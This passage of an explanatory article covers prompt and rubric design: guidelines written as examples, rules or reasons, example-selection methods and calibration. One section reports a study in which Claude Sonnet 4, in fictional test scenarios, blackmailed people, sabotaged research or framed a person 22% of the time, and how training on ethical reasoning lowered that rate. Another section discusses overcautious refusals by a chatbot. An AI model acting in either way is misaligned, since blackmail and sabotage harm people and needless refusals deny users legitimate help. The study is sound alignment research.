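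It's also unclear how long a list must be to cause the problem. The supplement describes prompts that name all 69 subcategories, but elsewhere the paper describes each prompt as listing only those for its own type of image, which would be 15 to 22. Also, only the prompt without the list demanded a very long and detailed description, and a prompt with both the list and that demand might have done better than either. The effect varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score fell by less than one point, GPT-5's by almost 7 and InternVL3.5-38B's by 15.

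These results may not apply to a judge that checks one criterion per call, because it has no list to imitate. However, many systems put several criteria into one call to save money, which can itself reduce accuracy. When Peng and colleagues gave judges four or five criteria at once, every judge they tested became less accurate on the coding records, often by 20 points or more. On the much shorter research reports, the changes were mostly small.

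A long rubric also makes each criterion count for less. In the medical example, an answer that fails to warn about ibuprofen loses 5 of 14 points, or 36%. If the rubric's author adds 40 minor criteria worth one point each, the same failure takes away 5 of 54 points, or 9%, and a dangerous answer can score 91%. The author could restore the penalty by giving the warning more weight, but would have to know which criteria deserve it. Qi and colleagues compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with a panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. In 10 of the rubrics, the less necessary criteria tended to carry more weight.

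## Behaviour guidelines written as examples, rules or reasons

Companies write guidelines that tell a chat model how to behave, whereas a rubric is for judging an answer that already exists. Some guidelines go into a system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of every conversation. AI companies also publish much longer guidelines for their models and use them in training. No author can foresee everything that users will write, so all guidelines leave some situations out. How the model handles those situations may depend on whether the author wrote examples, rules or reasons.

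### One instruction in three forms

Suppose the shop with the support inbox adds a chatbot that answers customers directly. The owner doesn't want it to commit the shop to anything that staff would have to approve. The system prompt could put this in three ways:

| Form | Text in the system prompt |
|---|---|
| Sample replies | For a late parcel: "Sorry about the wait, Ana. I've passed this to our delivery team, who will check with the courier." For a double charge: "Thanks for telling us, Tom. I've passed this to our billing team, who will look at both payments." |
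| Banned phrases | Never write "I promise", "guaranteed" or "you will get a refund". |
| Purpose | Customers make plans based on what you tell them, and only staff can approve refunds or exceptions to our policies, so don't make those decisions for them. |

A customer then writes, "My gift card expired yesterday. Can I still use it?" The shop often accepts cards that have only just expired, but a member of staff has to decide. None of the three texts mentions gift cards.

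The sample replies fit several rules. The model might pass every message to a team, which would be correct for the gift card question but not for one about opening hours. Or it might pass on only complaints, in which case it would answer the gift card question itself and could well say yes. Ten more samples about late parcels wouldn't show which rule is intended, but one about opening hours would help.

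The banned phrases don't help with the gift card, because "Yes, just enter the code at checkout" commits the shop without using any of them. The list also blocks "I'll ask our staff, but it isn't guaranteed to work", which is close to what the owner wants. The owner could add a phrase after every bad reply, but there are too many ways to word a commitment to ban them all.

The purpose does rule out the "yes", because accepting an expired card is an exception and only staff can approve exceptions. But the purpose has no clear limit. If the shop's website offers refunds within 30 days, the chatbot should confirm this to any customer who asks. An overcautious model might refuse, because refunds are for staff to approve. The owner could prevent this by adding that the chatbot may confirm any published policy.

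These are only the mistakes that each text leaves room for. How often a model makes them has to be measured.

### What Anthropic tells developers

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's reference page for its current Claude models, gives a similar example. The less effective prompt is "NEVER use ellipses". The more effective one says never to use ellipses because a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and won't be able to pronounce them. Anthropic adds that "Claude can generalize from the explanation."

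Anthropic doesn't spell out what the model would generalize to, but emoji, tables and long web addresses also sound bad when a machine reads them aloud, and the bare rule covers none of them. The better prompt keeps the rule and adds the reason, so even if that prompt works as Anthropic describes, the reason alone might not be enough.

Anthropic recommends that examples closely mirror the actual use, cover edge cases, and "vary enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns". The shop's two samples don't vary enough, since both answer a complaint and end by passing it to a team.

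Some models are less likely to fill gaps on their own. Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns that the model interprets prompts literally, particularly at lower effort settings, which limit how much work it puts into an answer. It "does not silently generalize an instruction from one item to another", so a developer who wants every section formatted the same way has to ask for every section, "not just the first one". Such a model probably wouldn't apply a rule about refunds to gift cards.

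That warning and the ellipses advice are compatible, since the warning concerns bare instructions and the advice concerns instructions with a reason. They are still in tension, and Anthropic gives no figures for how far an explanation offsets a model's literalness. Anthropic also lists literal instruction following among the topics of its guide to Claude Sonnet 5, but not for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The newer models may be just as literal, because their entries list only differences from earlier models.

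Literal reading can also lower recall. According to Anthropic, when developers tell Claude Opus 4.8 to review code and "only report high-severity issues", the model may find a bug, judge it less severe than that and leave it out, where earlier models would have reported it. The developers then see fewer bugs and may think the model has become worse at finding them. Anthropic suggests asking for every issue and filtering the list afterwards, or replacing "high-severity" with a concrete threshold, such as any bug that could cause a test failure.

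Prohibiting one habit can also lead a model to substitute another, as Anthropic illustrates with web design. Claude Opus 4.8 tends to give pages a cream background, and telling it not to use cream usually moves it to another fixed palette instead of producing variety. Specifying the colors works, as does having the model propose four designs before it builds one. A chatbot told not to say "I promise" could likewise switch to "rest assured".

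Rules can also stop being useful as models change. Anthropic offers developers a block of instructions against excessive bullet points and bold type, but warns that Claude Fable 5.1 already formats less than earlier models. With that model, the block can suppress structure that the content needs.

### Rules and judgment in the companies' own guidelines

A company faces the same choice on a larger scale when it decides how its models should behave everywhere. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company uses it in training. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic previously trained the model to follow a simple list of principles, such as preferring the least racist or sexist answer.

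Askell and colleagues grant that rules make behavior more predictable, violations easier to spot, and models harder for users to manipulate into behaving badly. But rules "often fail to anticipate every situation", and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Anthropic therefore generally prefers judgment, and keeps firm rules for cases where errors would have severe consequences, where the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. It also tries to explain the rules it does impose, so that ideally Claude would understand a situation well enough to write the rule itself.

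They also worry that a model can learn the wrong lesson from a rule. Suppose Claude is trained to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't serve the person. Claude might then generalize that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. The gift card rule failed because it was too narrow to cover a new situation, whereas here the model would learn a broader lesson that nobody intended. Askell and colleagues present this as a risk and report no test of this rule.

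OpenAI has moved in a similar direction with its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, the company argues that models need to understand human intentions and values so they can "exercise good judgment in ...". The revision groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent (which OpenAI calls the foundation), minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and taking care.

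The updated Model Spec also drops most of the detailed style guidance. An earlier version had a section on the model's default conversational style, which OpenAI summed up as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", and another on formatting, including bullet points and code snippets. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model's style should now adapt to what people prefer. But OpenAI kept a stronger default for objectivity. Users can ask the model to argue for one side, but it shouldn't do so just because it thinks they would like to hear it. OpenAI apparently trusts explicit requests more than the model's guesses about what users want, which could easily turn into flattery.

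The change is smaller than the new headings suggest. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain as defaults that users and developers can change. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He still reads the Spec as a set of rules for action, unlike the constitution, which emphasizes character. He also objects that the cuts to "style" removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which he doesn't consider matters of style.

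Only seven months earlier, OpenAI had argued for explicit rules in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It said that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make between values, and that the public can't debate where the limits should be if the only rule is to "be helpful and safe". A rule can also make up for missing context, since a model rarely has full information about a user's situation. The shop's chatbot, for example, can't work out who is allowed to approve a gift card exception unless somebody tells it, however good its judgment.

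Some rules become unnecessary as models improve. The Spec once advised models to show their work before answering problems that require calculations, but OpenAI reports that newer models learn to do this in training.

Both documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, but neither is evidence that the models do so. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Askell and colleagues say much the same about Claude and the constitution.

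### Experiments on reasons

Experiments that compare sample replies, rules and reasons within a prompt, on situations that the prompt leaves out, are hard to find. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a related question at Anthropic, but they changed the model's training instead of its prompt. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. On average, it misbehaved 22% of the time. They then trained it further on several sets of responses:

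| Further training | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|
| none | 22% |
| similar scenarios, correct behavior | 15% |
| similar scenarios, correct behavior with more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| the same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

The first set contained about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted a temptation much like those in the tests. Training on it helped surprisingly little. For the second set, Kutasov and colleagues generated new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to work openly within established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The new responses reasoned more about ethics, whereas the earlier ones often ignored the temptation. The difference in results was similar when the sets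 were the same size, so the amount of data doesn't explain it.

The model behaved correctly in both sets, so the reasons could explain the difference in results, but the extra instructions may also have changed what else the model did. In one published transcript, it planned to document the situation openly and to challenge an unfair decision through proper channels. Training on such responses gives a model examples of a good alternative to the forbidden act as well as a reason against it.

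The advice set is more informative about situations that the examples leave out, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens (pieces of text, usually a word or part of one) of this set worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. The model trained on the advice set also did better in a broader assessment of misbehavior.

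The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of making the set, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, barely lower than with no further training. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the set works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. But the rewriting could have improved both the reasoning and the advice, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

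They trace the original misbehavior to a gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools. They hypothesize that in situations its safety training doesn't cover, a model falls back on what it learned from general text, which includes plenty of science fiction about dangerous AIs. Zhang and colleagues' moderation filter also seemed to fall back on its general training when given toxic comments, but the result was good. Whether a gap does harm therefore depends partly on what the model would do without guidance.

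None of this shows that a sentence of explanation in a prompt has the same effect as thousands of training transcripts. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing that. In their filter, a written exemption worked better than a single relabeled post, and adding short reasons to the examples removed most of the false alarms. But the exemption named the posts it covered, and the examples with reasons came from the same platform as the test posts. A direct test would give one model the same instruction in each form, then count the commitments it wrongly makes and the harmless questions it refuses.

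### What examples do better

Reasons are a poor way to convey tone and format. "Be brief and friendly" could mean one sentence or six. The shop's two sample replies show that a reply should have two sentences, the customer's first name and no exclamation marks. OpenAI says its own examples also model a tone and style that can be "difficult to convey in prose". Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. It finds that samples of suitably short writing tend to work better for keeping Claude Opus 4.8 concise than samples of what to avoid or instructions about what not to do.

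Even a prompt without sample replies can act as an example of style. Anthropic notes that removing markdown from a prompt can reduce markdown in the answers. Markdown is the set of symbols that mark formatting such as headings and bold type.

Examples can also limit how widely a model applies a reason. Askell and colleagues want Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and explain this mostly through cases. Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several options, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. In a passage of the new Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI similarly warns that a purely literal model fails in cases nobody anticipated, and that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgment with its own.

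Examples clarify a guideline most when they lie close to its limit. OpenAI includes few examples in its Model Spec and usually picks hard requests, often pairing a good reply with a bad one. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good reply starts on the plan, and the bad one first demands an ethical justification. A request for a bakery's business plan would not have been a useful example, because any model would write the plan without demanding a justification. Mowshowitz thinks many of the examples added in October have answers too obvious to show what to do in difficult cases.

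The shop's owner could keep the stated purpose and replace the two samples. In one new sample, the chatbot would pass the expired gift card case to staff, and in the other it would confirm the 30-day refund policy.

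## Choosing examples to cover more kinds of input

The shop's owner could pick two sample replies by hand, but a company with thousands of labelled messages can have a program pick the prompt's examples from that collection, called the candidate pool. CLINC150, one of the collections that Grote and colleagues used to test out-of-scope requests, has 150 intents, so a program that picks ten examples can cover at most ten of them, or about 7%.

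The program can use the same ten examples in every prompt or choose a new ten for each incoming message, called the query. The prompt still omits at least 140 intents when the examples are chosen for each query, but this matters less if one of them shows the query's intent.

### Similar examples or varied ones

The simplest way to choose examples for a query is by similarity. The program turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and takes the candidates nearest to the query. This can fill the prompt with examples that are nearly the same. Suppose a customer writes, "You charged me twice for a parcel that never came." The three nearest candidates may all be about double charges, leaving the prompt with no examples about deliveries.

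Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, tested a compromise. Their program picks examples one at a time, and each pick maximizes

```
α × similarity to the query  +  (1 − α) × difference from the examples already picked
```

where the difference is one minus the average similarity to those examples. They set α to ½ for the main comparison. Llama 3.1 8B scored as follows with four examples:

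| Task | Random examples | Most similar | Half similarity, half difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 91.3% | 94.1% | 92.8% |
| Turning geography questions into database queries | 12.5% | 62.8% | 71.1% |
| Reading comprehension | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| School mathematics | 82.2% | 82.0% | 81.7% |

Near-copies do no harm on film reviews, where the model makes a single judgment, but a database query has several parts, and a varied set of examples is more likely to show all of them. In reading comprehension, random examples did best, so coverage can't explain that result. The model could largely do that task already. One random example raised its score from 42% to 69%, mostly by showing the answer format, and three more added only seven points.

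Other results are also mixed. *Exploring the Role of Diversity in Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (Kapuriya and Ganguly, 2025) reports consistent gains from reranking similar examples to make their topics more varied. On the 19 robot-control tasks in *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026), similar examples did no better than random ones, but selecting examples for usefulness raised the success rate by 10.8 points over selecting similar ones. Similarity and variety are stand-ins for usefulness, which is harder to measure.

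### Estimating what a set leaves out

*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) describes coverage methods as judging the composition of the whole set as well as the quality of each example. In *UCS*, Xin, Li and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, Unseen Coverage Selection, which adds a coverage score to an existing selection method.

The program runs every candidate input, without its label, through the same model that will answer the queries. It averages the model's internal states into one embedding per input. It then describes each embedding as a mixture of 64 basic patterns and groups inputs with similar mixtures into clusters. An input unlike all the others forms a cluster of its own.

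For any set of examples, the program can now count how many clusters appear once (f₁), twice (f₂) and so on. It uses these counts to estimate how many new clusters would turn up if someone drew more examples from the pool.

The estimate comes from ecology. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) describes how the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the early 1940s, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. The statisticians Good and Toulmin later published a formula that alternately adds and subtracts these counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on), which gives an estimate of 75 new species.

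*A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* derives the alternating signs. Suppose that a trip catches an average of r butterflies of some species, and that the catches follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events. The chance of missing the species on the first trip and catching it on a second trip of the same length is

```
e^(−r) × (1 − e^(−r))  =  r e^(−r)  −  r² e^(−r) / 2!  +  r³ e^(−r) / 3!  −  …
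```

The terms on the right are the chances of catching the species exactly once, exactly twice and exactly three times on one trip. Summing each term over all species gives the expected values of f₁, f₂ and f₃, which the collector can replace with the actual counts.

If the second trip is t times as long as the first, the formula becomes

```
unseen(t) = t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − …
total(t)  = clusters in the set + unseen(t)
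```

Xin and colleagues call t the expansion factor. If four clusters appear once and three appear twice in a set of ten examples, the estimate with t = 1 is 4 − 3 = 1 unseen cluster. The set contains seven clusters, so the estimated total is 8.

Their default is t = 5, which would give 5 × 4 − 25 × 3, or minus 55 unseen clusters. They therefore multiply each term by a smoothing weight between 0 and 1, which is smaller for the higher powers of t, and replace any negative result with zero. The program then looks for the set of ten examples that maximizes

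```
score from the existing method  +  λ × total(t)
```

where λ sets how much coverage counts. At λ = 0, the program chooses exactly as the existing method would.

### A random catch and a chosen set

Good and Toulmin's formula assumes that the observations are random draws, but this program chooses its examples to make the estimate high. In the example above, with t = 1, replacing one duplicate with an example from a new cluster increases the clusters shown from seven to eight but raises the estimated total from 8 to 12. Ten examples from ten different clusters give an estimated total of 20, even if the pool has only ten clusters. In a random sample, a lack of duplicates suggests that many clusters are still unseen, but here it results from how the program chose the examples.

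The formula can tolerate some dependence between observations. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, notes that butterflies of one species gather in the same places, so individual butterflies are not independent observations, though the catches from different days may be. Eriksson proves that the formula still works well for such batches at t up to 1 if their size is limited. This result doesn't help here, because the choice of each example depends on the others in the set.

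Ten examples are also very few for t = 5. Orlitsky and colleagues proved upper limits on the error of smoothed estimates, measured as the average squared error divided by the square of the largest possible answer. Leaving out constant factors, their best limit for ten examples and t = 5 is about 0.49. Always guessing half the largest possible answer gives an error of at most 0.25, so the limit doesn't show that a smoothed estimate would be any better than that guess.

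The program has already assigned every candidate to a cluster, so it could count the clusters that a set leaves out instead of estimating. It makes more sense to treat the total as a score that rewards variety, and to judge it by whether the chosen examples improve the answers.

### What the coverage score adds

Xin and colleagues tested this on BANKING77, CLINC150 and HWU64, with ten examples per prompt and three small, open, instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B). They added the coverage score to three existing methods. The averages below are over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

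| Existing method | What it chooses | Average accuracy alone | Average with coverage score | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote-k | one varied, representative set for all queries | 62.4% | 64.5% | 6.2 points |
| MDL | for each query, the set that leaves the model least uncertain | 78.3% | 79.1% | 1.6 points |
| DPP | for each query, relevant examples that differ from each other | 79.9% | 80.5% | 2.0 points |

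With the coverage score, Qwen gained 6.2 points on HWU64, rising from 60.9% to 67.1%. Methods that already adapt to the query gained much less. Choosing examples for each query made a difference of about 16 to 18 points on average, far more than the coverage score did.

The largest gains also come from a different calculation. Vote-k scores candidates one at a time, so Xin and colleagues gave each candidate a bonus for rarity instead of using the total for a whole set. They based the bonus on an older rule by Good and Alan Turing, which corrects a cluster's size s before using it to estimate how common the cluster is:

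```
corrected size = (s + 1) × (number of clusters of size s + 1) ÷ (number of clusters of size s)
```

The formula for a whole set therefore accounts only for the gains with MDL and DPP, which averaged 0.8 and 0.6 points. None of the 27 comparisons showed a loss, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Xin and colleagues tuned λ separately for each combination, and a λ close to zero leaves the existing method almost unchanged.

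In their test of the two parts of the total, using Llama on HWU64, DPP scored 56.5% alone and 57.1% with the full total. Adding only the count of clusters in the set lowered accuracy to 54.3%, and adding only the unseen estimate lowered it to 54.1%. It's hard to see why two terms that each lower accuracy should raise it together, unless the tuned λ happened to suit only the sum.

They also tested the method on three sets of hard reasoning problems, where the largest gain was 12.5 percentage points. Each set had only 40 test questions, so the largest gain amounts to five more correct answers.

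A cluster isn't the same as an intent, either. On BANKING77, one cluster held 8,970 of about 10,000 candidates, so it must have mixed many intents. Some small clusters were much more coherent, such as one made up of seven requests from people who couldn't verify their identity. On CLINC150, all ten examples that Vote-k chose for Qwen with the rarity bonus were the only members of their clusters, so each was unlike anything else in the pool. Accuracy still rose by 4.1 points, but Xin and colleagues don't report how many intents the chosen sets represented, or whether accuracy rose on the intents they left out.

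The results show that a model can often identify an intent without an example of it. With Vote-k's fixed ten examples, Qwen got 70% of the CLINC150 requests right. If the test requests were spread evenly over the 150 intents, the examples covered the intents of only about 7% of them, so at least nine in ten of the correct answers were for intents without an example. Llama got 35% of the BANKING77 requests right with no examples at all, so these models, unlike those in Liu's test, must have had the missing labels from another source, such as a list in the prompt or a program that compared only the permitted labels.

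On that dataset, Vote-k's ten fixed examples raised Llama's accuracy to only 42%, while the ten examples MDL chose for each request raised it to 72%. With 20 chosen examples, accuracy fell to 64%, so adding examples does not reliably fill gaps.

### Covering the topics of one question

Coverage can also mean how well the examples cover a single query, as in the moderation system that chose examples to match a video's title. Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, developed a method of this kind called TopicK. They extract a list of topics from the pool, have GPT-4o mark the main topics of each candidate, and train a small network to predict topics from an embedding. They also measure how often the answering model gets questions on each topic right without examples. Each candidate then gets the score

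```
sum over topics of   weight in the query × weight in the candidate
                     ─────────────────────────────────────────────
                        model's accuracy on the topic without examples
```

plus a term for ordinary similarity. After each pick, only topics that the chosen examples don't yet cover count towards the next score.

The division makes the program favor topics the model handles poorly. This is sensible because the model gains little from examples of what it already handles well, such as toxic comments in Zhang and colleagues' moderation filter.

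In one test question, the model had to name organisms that mainly eat plants. TopicK chose three examples, about carnivores, herbivores and omnivores, and the model became steadily more confident in the correct answer, "herbivore". But the second example began "Herbivores are heterotrophs that eat only or mainly what?" and gave the answer "Plants", so it practically supplied the test answer. In knowledge tests like this, some of the benefit of covering a topic may come from facts in the examples.

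Kweon and colleagues tested six open models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on six datasets with eight examples per prompt. TopicK had the highest accuracy in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. The margins were mostly small, with an average relative improvement of 1.59% over the strongest rival methods. One of the larger gains was on legal questions, where Llama-3.2-1B scored 51.7% with TopicK and 48.7% with the best rival method.

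They also tested closed models, with five examples per prompt. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored 70.3% with no examples, 74.3% with the most similar ones and 78.6% with TopicK. GPT-4o-mini's scores were 61.7%, 70.3% and 72.4%.

To see how much coverage contributed, Kweon and colleagues let TopicK pick examples on topics it had already covered. Llama-3.2-1B's scores then fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points on three datasets. Removing the adjustment for the model's existing knowledge lowered scores about as much, so avoiding repetition explains only part of the gain over choosing examples by similarity alone.

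### Coverage of labels

Two studies from 2024 dealt more directly with which labels the examples show. *Effective Demonstration Annotation for In-Context Learning via Language Model-Based Determinantal Point Process* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for choosing which inputs to label when people can label only a few. The method gives priority to inputs that differ from each other and are predictable to the model.

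With four labelled examples, the method and random selection gave Llama 2 7B these results:

| Dataset | Examples chosen by the method | Accuracy | Random examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC: sort questions by type | four question types | 49.6% | three question types | 40.6% |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | all "equivalent" | 61.4% | both labels | 47.3% |

Wider label coverage coincided with higher accuracy on TREC and lower accuracy on MRPC. The accuracies are averages over several runs, but the labels come from one printed set of examples for each method, so this is only loose evidence of a link between coverage and accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that task difficulty matters and that uneven labels may be closer to real data.

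The wording of their prompts could also explain the result. The MRPC prompt includes both possible answers, "equivalent" and "not equivalent", so it names the label that the examples leave out. The TREC prompt doesn't list the question types, so a type without an example doesn't appear in the prompt at all. About two thirds of the sentence pairs in MRPC are also equivalent, so four examples labelled "equivalent" could raise accuracy just by making the model give that answer more often, while lowering recall on the other label. Wang and colleagues report only overall accuracy for this test.

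Berger, Baumel and Stanovsky (2024), in *In-Context Learning on a Budget*, studied a task in which the model marks the names of people, places, organizations and so on in a text. They selected small pools of texts for labelling, and each prompt used the five examples in the pool most similar to the query. Pools with a more even mix of name types tended to give better results, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.54 for three large models on two datasets. But these correlations don't show that the more even mix caused the improvement, because the pools varied widely in size. A larger pool may well have a more even mix, and would probably help anyway by offering closer matches to the query.

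Random selection did about as well as the methods designed to give a varied or representative pool. The only clearly worse method chose the texts that were most similar, on average, to all the test texts. It may have done worse because typical texts resemble each other, so choosing them leaves out the less common kinds.

Random selection also misses rare categories. If deletion requests make up 3% of the shop's mail, a random set of ten messages has a 74% chance of containing none, since 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74. With 100 messages, the chance falls to about 5%.

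### When the pool lacks the category

No selection method can show the model a category that is missing from the candidate pool. Suppose the shop labelled its messages before it had a privacy team, so none of them has a privacy label. For a deletion request, selecting by similarity will pick messages with plausible but wrong labels such as "login", as it did for the unknown intents in Grote and colleagues' prompts. Selecting for variety would add messages about other topics, such as parcels and refunds. Xin and colleagues' estimate covers only clusters in the pool.

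Xiao and colleagues found that variety helps when the example pool and the queries come from different sources. When they used shopping reviews as examples for judging film reviews, their mixed method did better than choosing examples by similarity alone, although similarity alone had done better when the examples were also film reviews. But both pools contained positive and negative reviews, so neither label was missing.

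The Good–Turing approach is more useful on the shop's incoming mail than on a chosen set of examples. Suppose the staff sort 200 randomly picked messages into kinds, and 12 kinds appear only once. For one more message, t is 1/200, and the estimate is almost exactly f₁ divided by the number of messages read. So the chance that the next message is of a kind not yet seen is about 12/200, or 6%.

The staff should spread the sample over many days, for the reason Eriksson gives about butterflies. A website failure can bring in fifty nearly identical complaints in an afternoon, and these are not independent observations. The estimate also doesn't show which kinds are missing, so the staff would have to keep reading to find them.

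## Other faults that examples cause in a prompt

A prompt can have an example of every category and still lead a model to pick the wrong one, because examples also affect how often the model picks each label, how strict it is and what form its answers take. Suppose the shop's model keeps filing deletion requests under "delivery", and the staff add a privacy example. The new example changes several of these at once, so accuracy may improve even if a missing category wasn't the problem.

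### Labels that come too often or too late

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four film reviews labeled positive or negative, followed by a new one to label. The model favored the most frequent label in the examples, which they call majority-label bias, and labels near the end of the prompt, which they call recency bias. When a negative example followed three positive ones, the model labeled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half were positive. In another test, reordering the examples raised accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

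The symptoms resemble those of a missing category, since one label loses recall and another loses precision. Reordering the same examples helps to separate the two. If the errors follow the last label, the cause is recency. A withheld category should stay weak in every order, because no order supplies the missing example. (Liu's advice to end with a corrective example makes deliberate use of recency.)

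Zhao and colleagues also proposed a remedy, contextual calibration. They kept the prompt's examples but replaced the new review with "N/A", which has no sentiment. With one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 should have given each label 50%, but it gave "positive" 61.8%. The correction divides this tilt out:

```
corrected score  =  probability of the label for the real input
                    ────────────────────────────────────────────
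                    probability of the label for the empty input
```

Suppose the model gives a real review 60% for "positive" and 40% for "negative". The corrected scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the answer changes to "negative".

With four examples, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's average accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9%. On film reviews, where the model already scored 93.6%, it added less than a percentage point. The gain also depends on the empty input used. In one film-review test, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the input was "the" and 79.4% when it was "the man."

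Calibration can also repair some of the harm from missing categories. One of the datasets has 14 topics, so a prompt with one example leaves out 13. That example lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%, and calibration raised it to 61.6%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to majority-label bias because the model often repeated the example's label. But in a one-example prompt, that label is the majority because all the others are missing, so we can't tell the two faults apart.

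If leaving a label out of the examples only makes it less probable on every input, dividing the label's probability by its probability on an empty input corrects this. But the model can't learn from this division that this shop files deletion requests under "login". The method also requires the label probabilities, which a program that receives only the written answer doesn't have. And it makes all labels equally likely for an empty message, which suits a test with equal numbers of each label better than an inbox where 3% of messages are deletion requests.

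### Examples that change how strict a model is

Examples in a prompt can shift where a model draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers. Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UDHRBench*. Four chatbots answered 1,124 questions about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and experts marked whether each answer was consistent with it. Four models then acted as judges and tried to reproduce the experts' verdicts, first from instructions alone and then with four examples added. Two of the examples were violations and two were not, with one clear case and one borderline case in each pair.

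The table below gives the share of violations that each judge found and the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flagged. The last two columns give d′, a standard measure of how well a judge tells the two groups apart, calculated here from the study's counts:

```
d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)
```

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. If a judge only becomes stricter or more lenient, both terms move together and d′ stays roughly the same.

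| Judge | Violations found: no examples | Violations found: four examples | Wrongly flagged: no examples | Wrongly flagged: four examples | d′: no examples | d′: four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8% | 88.3% | 11.2% | 9.5% | 2.49 | 2.50 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79.1% | 76.5% | 6.8% | 6.0% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 81.2% | 8.6% | 6.4% | 2.28 | 2.41 |
| Fanar | 25.7% | 45.2% | 0.9% | 2.7% | 1.72 | 1.81 |

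The examples made Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, much stricter and the other three models slightly more lenient. Fanar's ability to detect, as measured by d′, hardly changed, even though its recall rose by almost 20 points. Gemini's d′ rose a little more, so the examples may have helped it slightly. Raad and colleagues likewise conclude that the examples mainly changed how strict the judges were.

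The borderline answers support this. Experts had marked 711 answers as partly consistent with the Declaration, but the judges could only accept or reject them. Fanar accepted about 91% of these answers without examples in the prompt and 76% with examples. GPT-4o-mini, the strictest judge, accepted 38% without examples and 41% with them.

A shift in strictness moves misses and false alarms in opposite directions, and should do so across many kinds of input. A coverage gap should produce misses mainly in the kind of input that the examples leave out. The totals above can't rule out that a gap is also present, because they combine all 30 articles of the Declaration, and four examples can't illustrate them all. Replacing the borderline examples with clear ones on the same topics would help separate the two causes. Topic coverage would stay the same, so if both error rates changed, the borderline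 examples were probably determining how strict the model was.

### Answers copied from the examples

A model may also give an example's answer instead of working out its own. *CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026) reports this from preliminary tests of how well models analyze physics data. A typical prompt gives three tables of simulated measurements with the energy level to be found in each (2.71, 15.98 and 8.01 electronvolts), then asks for the level in a fourth. Models sometimes repeated one of the three numbers, though the paper doesn't report how often. Wong and colleagues made sure that no test answer matched an example's answer, so that copying couldn't raise a score.

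As in Liu's test, the examples then never included the right answer. The omission is harmless here, because three measured energies don't look like a complete list of the possible answers.

Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 four completed factual statements, such as where someone was born, and asked it to complete another. It repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although the correct answer was among them only 24.7% of the time.

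Copying is easy to spot when the answers are numbers, since a wrong answer that exactly matches an example's, such as 15.98, is unlikely to be a coincidence. When the task is labeling emails, every answer is one of a few labels, so a copied label looks like any other mistake. Replacing an example with one that has a different answer tests for copying in both cases. If the wrong answers change to match the new example's, the model was copying.

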